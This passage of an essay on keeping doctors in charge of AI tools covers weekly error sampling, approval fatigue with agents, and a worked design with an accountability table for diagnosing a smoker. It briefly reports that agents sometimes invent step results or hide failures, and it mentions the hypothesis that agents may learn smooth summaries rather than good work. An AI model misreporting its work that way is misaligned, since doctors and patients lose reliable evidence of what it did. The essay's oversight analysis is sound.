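Even a short reason, like those the radiology residents gave in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, can suggest whether she looked at the image again or deferred to the AI. A sincere reason can still be wrong, but one written on the day of the decision is better evidence than one reconstructed for a tribunal a year later.

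### Monitoring across many cases

A hospital can notice a decline that no single doctor could see. In the earlier example, an update raises a system's error rate from 2% to 10%. Suppose experts recheck 100 randomly chosen outputs each week, recognise every error, and raise an alarm if they find seven or more. At the 2% error rate, they would raise a false alarm about once every five years. After the update, they would have an 88% chance of raising the alarm in the first week.

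The experts' time is expensive, but this is probably the best protection against what happened in the heart-sound study, where people doubted themselves because they believed an outdated accuracy figure. It gives doctors a current figure to guide their trust and makes somebody responsible for updating it. A developer can detect rarer failures by pooling results from many hospitals, but this helps the hospitals only if the developer shares what it finds.

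Hospitals can also monitor the overseers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as many outputs, or fail to ask for more information when the stakes rise. These are only warning signs, since a doctor may get faster because she has become more skilled.

### Why AI agents strain these arrangements

The arrangements so far mostly assume that a person can examine the AI's contributions before they take effect. That becomes difficult when an agent carries out a long series of actions. Suppose an agent arranges follow-up for 30 patients a day and takes 40 actions for each. A doctor who spent ten seconds approving each of the 1,200 actions would need three hours and 20 minutes a day. She would probably soon start clicking "approve" without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

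The agent's activity is also hard to follow because it produces plans, reasoning, requests to other software and messages to other agents, often faster than anyone can read them. Agents sometimes invent the results of a step or hide a failure, so a summary of the agent's work is not reliable evidence of what it did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that stop buttons and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

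Mitchell and colleagues summarise the long-term problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who mostly watches gets less practice at the task and loses track of the situation, so she is less prepared to step in when she needs to. They also suggest that if developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write smooth summaries rather than to work well. This feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but they did not observe it.

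Their remedies include many of the measures above, plus breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and targets that don't reward speed. They also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output. They note that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits keep working even when the overseer's judgement is failing, so these are a sensible place to start. But much of the evidence comes from older forms of automation, so hospitals would still need to test the remedies with agents.

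One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. This shows that the task is harder, but people might still learn it. Experience may not help, however, if working with AI erodes their skills, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests it can. Another objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to watch them. Even then, a patient harmed by an agent's action could reasonably expect a person to explain it.

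*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of such agents. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and that agents that have proved reliable need fewer approvals. If the doctor approves only the three actions per patient that would be hardest to undo, and spends a full minute on each, she needs an hour and a half instead of more than three hours.

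Important choices can be hard to recognize. An agent that reads the wrong year's scan has done nothing irreversible, but every later step may depend on that scan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent didn't show its user and locate the evidence for them. A good monitor would give the doctor fewer, more important choices to check, though the hospital would have to test how many it missed.

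### A design for the smoker's diagnosis

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to work with a language model to diagnose patients like the smoker, and also uses software that reads X-rays. The doctor first writes down her provisional diagnosis, her reasons and the next test she would order. The model produces its own list without access to hers, so that its list can't shift towards her answer as GPT-4's did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. They discuss the case only after both have finished.

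She cannot check all 20 of the model's suggestions, so she needs a rule for choosing. A suggestion that adds a possible diagnosis or test will usually cost the smoker little if it is wrong. One that leads her to drop lung cancer or send him home could cost him his life. Suppose that five of the 20 suggestions are reassuring in this way, that 2% of all suggestions are wrong, and that a wrong reassuring one does nine times as much harm as any other wrong suggestion. The expected harm without checking is

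(5 × 0.02 × 9) + (15 × 0.02 × 1) = 1.2 units.

If she checks five suggestions at random and catches 80% of the errors in them, the harm falls to 0.96. If she instead checks the five reassuring ones, it falls to 0.48. She can therefore accept most additions to the list without checking them, and also routine outputs that the hospital samples, such as measurements of a shadow on the film. She should still question additions that would lead to an invasive procedure.

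The doctor must judge for herself whether the smoker resembles the patients for whom the hospital approved the software, and she needs the authority to order a CT scan if he doesn't. She must also check any reason for dropping cancer as a possible diagnosis against the original notes or results, and ask the patient what he wants. If she wrote "cancer" at the start and now wants to rule it out without a scan, a second doctor should judge the case without seeing the discussion.

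The hospital rechecks a random sample of the software's readings every week and returns to standard reading if the alarm goes off. For the language model, the hospital compares the final diagnoses with what patients turn out to have and tells the doctors the results. It also plants occasional errors, limits how many cases each doctor handles in a session, and doesn't reward doctors for speed or agreeing with the AI. If an agent books the scans, the hospital checks the bookings against the scanner's own schedule instead of relying on the agent's report.

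The hospital also decides in advance who will answer for each kind of error.

| What went wrong | Who answers | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| The software missed a tumour on a kind of film it was approved for | The senior radiologist who approved it | How the hospital tested it and why that rate of misses was acceptable |
| The doctor sent him home after a normal film despite his history | The doctor | Why his history didn't call for a CT scan |
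| The language model misreported a blood result, and she dropped cancer because of it | The doctor | Why she didn't look up the result |
| The software got worse after an update, and nobody noticed | The head of monitoring | What the weekly samples showed and who acted on them |
| The doctor had no time to check the reassuring suggestions | The hospital's managers | Why they set that workload |
| An agent failed to book the scan | The manager responsible for the agent | Why the check against the schedule didn't catch it |
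| The manufacturer knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it | The manufacturer | What it knew and when |

Several rows can apply to the same case, and one person's failure doesn't excuse another's. A medical tribunal usually can't question the manufacturer, so the hospital should require the manufacturer, as a condition of purchase, to disclose information and cooperate with investigations. The hospital should also name one person to collect the answers and meet the smoker, even if nobody was at fault. Otherwise, each person he asks might refer him to someone else.

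This design takes more of the doctors' time than letting them chat with a language model, and no trial has tested it as a whole. A hospital could first compare it with ordinary care on a few hundred patients, counting missed cancers, unnecessary scans and hours spent. If the hospital can't spare the time for the checks, it would do better to leave the diagnosis to the doctor and use the AI as an independent reader that can only prompt a second look.
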